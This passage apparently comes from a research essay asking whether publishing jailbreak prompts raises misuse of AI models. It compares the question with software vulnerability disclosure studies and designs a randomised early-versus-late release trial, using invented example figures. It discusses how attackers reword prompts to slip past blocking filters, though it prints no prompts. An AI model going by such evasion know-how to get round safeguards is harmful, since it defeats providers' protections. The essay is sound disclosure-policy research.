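### What happened after disclosures of software flaws

Researchers have studied how publication affects attacks for much longer in software security. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used decoy computers to record attacks on flaws that were secret, public without a patch, or public with a patch. On average, patched flaws drew the most attacks. When a vendor released a patch for a previously secret flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. When the flaw was already public,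 releasing a patch reduced attacks.

*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2011) compared immediate public disclosure of software vulnerabilities with more restricted disclosure, using security alerts from 960 clients of a US security company. After immediate disclosure, attacks began sooner and reached slightly more of the possible targets, but the total number of attacks was slightly lower. Perhaps publicity led defenders to act sooner, which made later attacks less worthwhile.

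A second study, *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (2012) by Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, examined programmes that pay researchers for flaws and tell the vendor before the public. Over two years of alerts, flaws that went through these programmes were less likely to be exploited than others, and attacks on them were fewer and spread more slowly. This is the closest software research comes to evidence for an embargo.

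Disclosure also puts pressure on vendors to release patches, and withholding a flaw without a deadline removes that pressure. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that vendors were nearly two and a half times as likely to patch an outstanding flaw at any given moment once it was public. If the chance of a patch were 1% a day before disclosure and 2.5% afterwards, the average wait would drop from 100 days to 40.

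*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) found a much larger effect on attackers. The study identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited for about ten months, on average, before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. The study had no comparison group of flaws that stayed secret, so some of the increase might have happened anyway.

The security company VulnCheck (2025) counted 768 software flaws that were first publicly reported as exploited in 2024. Attackers had used 23.6% of them on or before the day of disclosure, so delaying disclosure longer would not have prevented the first attacks on those flaws. The figures do not separate the effect of publishing a description of a flaw from the effect of publishing working attack code, which is closer to publishing a prompt.

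Together, these studies suggest that early disclosure leads to earlier attacks and faster repairs, but its effect on the total number of attacks is uncertain. None randomly assigned flaws to early or late disclosure. Researchers may disclose some types of flaw sooner than others, and attackers may prefer those types for reasons unrelated to when they are disclosed.

Jailbreaks also differ from software flaws in ways that limit the comparison:

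- Attackers can study a software patch to find the flaw it repairs, which may explain the jump in attacks that Arora and colleagues saw. A provider can update the filter on its own servers without revealing the prompt.
- Software customers often take months to install a patch, and attackers exploit the delay. A provider can change a hosted model for everyone at once.
- A good software flaw can be hard to replace. Jailbreaks are often interchangeable, so attacks with one prompt can fall to zero while misuse stays the same.
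- An attempt to break into a computer has an identifiable target. A jailbreak may have no victim until someone acts on the answer, which usually happens where the provider cannot see it.

The software studies apply better to prompt injections than to jailbreaks, because prompt injections have identifiable targets and addressing them often requires action from many companies.

### A direct test of early and late release

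A provider and a group of researchers could measure the effect of publication with a randomised trial. They would start with several hundred unpublished prompts that the researchers already intended to release, so the trial would change only the release dates. They would pair prompts with similar targets, methods and success rates, then randomly choose one from each pair to publish now and hold the other for six months. Existing releases can't replace this random assignment. In b3, for example, the withheld attacks are stronger than the public ones, so their strength could explain a difference in use.

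The provider would then search its logs from before and after the first release date for near-copies of every prompt. The researchers should decide in advance how similar a text must be to count as a match. Anyone who checks doubtful matches should not know which prompts are public. The results might look like this, in matches per million requests (the numbers are invented).

| Prompts | Before release date | After release date | Rise |
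|---|---|---|---|
| Released early | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Held back | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The held prompts also became more common, perhaps because other people discovered them or because jailbreaking became more popular. For the same reasons, the released prompts would probably have risen by about 2 matches per million requests without release, so release accounts for about 6 of the increase of 8.

A provider would need a lot of traffic to measure this. If each of the four figures came from one million requests, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8, and the result could easily be chance. With 100 million requests behind each figure, the margin would be about 0.8. These margins assume that every match is independent, but one released prompt might spread widely and account for the whole increase. The researchers would therefore need many pairs and should report how the effect varied between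 them.

Matching near-copies also avoids the false alarms of a general jailbreak detector. A detector that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless requests would produce about 1,000 false alarms per million requests, far more than the ten real matches in the example.

The provider should also count how many of the copies got a harmful answer. If 30% of the six extra copies per million requests did, release would have led to 1.8 more harmful answers per million. The researchers would then have to track the held prompts for six months after those were released too. If copies of the held prompts increased as much and succeeded as often, holding them back would only have postponed the misuse. If copies increased as much but the provider's new filters blocked them, the delay would have prevented it.

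More copies of a released prompt do not necessarily mean more jailbreaking, because some users would otherwise have tried a different prompt. The total number of jailbreaks is so large that a small increase would not be noticeable. Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among the roughly 19,700 real user prompts they screened for their dataset, or about 2,700 per million. Six more per million would raise that rate by only about 0.2%. The provider could instead check whether the accounts that used a released prompt had already succeeded with other prompts.

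Researchers could ethically randomise the release dates of moderately effective prompts if they removed the harmful requests and told every affected provider first. Including a strong jailbreak for biological weapons would be unethical, so the trial would not measure how much withholding such a prompt reduces misuse.

### What spillover and rewording would hide

The calculation assumes that releasing one group of prompts has no effect on the other, but someone who reads a released prompt may learn the method and write something close to a held prompt. Suppose this accounts for 1.5 of the held group's rise of 2. Without any release, matches in the held group would have risen by only 0.5, so the true effect on the released prompts is 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, not 6. The release also caused the 1.5 additional matches in the held group, which the calculation treats as background.

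Spillover can also work in the opposite direction. If the released prompts drew users away from the held ones, the held group would rise less than it would have without the release. If it would otherwise have risen by 3, the true effect on the released prompts is 8 − 3 = 5, and the trial's estimate is too high.

Researchers can reduce spillover by randomising whole families of similar prompts, so that a released prompt has no close relative in the held group. The Arena collection shows why this matters, since its largest family had 63 nearly identical attacks. But prompts in the same family tend to become popular together, so each adds less information. For families of *m* prompts whose results have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of prompts is the actual number divided by

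1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With 200 prompts in families of ten and a correlation of 0.5 within each family, the trial would be about as informative as one with 36 unrelated prompts.

A search for near-copies could still find prompts with small changes like those Google saw in January 2025, which were mostly to the final instruction, but it would miss a full paraphrase or a translation. If the search found ten close copies per million in the released group but missed another ten uses that were reworded, the group's true rise would be 18 per million. If it missed no reworded uses in the held group, the true difference between the groups would be 16 instead of 6.

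This error would probably affect the two groups unequally. Once a prompt is public, providers may block the original text, which gives attackers a reason to change it. The number of close copies could then fall while total use, including altered versions, stayed the same or grew, and providers might wrongly conclude that attackers had lost interest.

Searching by behaviour would catch some of the rewordings. Piet and colleagues developed a method that separates the jailbreak in a suspicious prompt from the harmful request, then tests whether it still works with ten other harmful requests. The method caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful answer, but it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, or 10,000 per million. A provider could use it to find candidates for people to compare with the prompts in the trial, though they might struggle to tell a distant paraphrase from an independent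 discovery.

Some use of the prompts would not appear in the provider's logs. Attackers can run an open-weight model on their own computers, or take a prompt that fails on one provider's model to another provider's. If several providers took part, each could search its own logs for the same prompts and share only the totals, without handing over any user's conversations.
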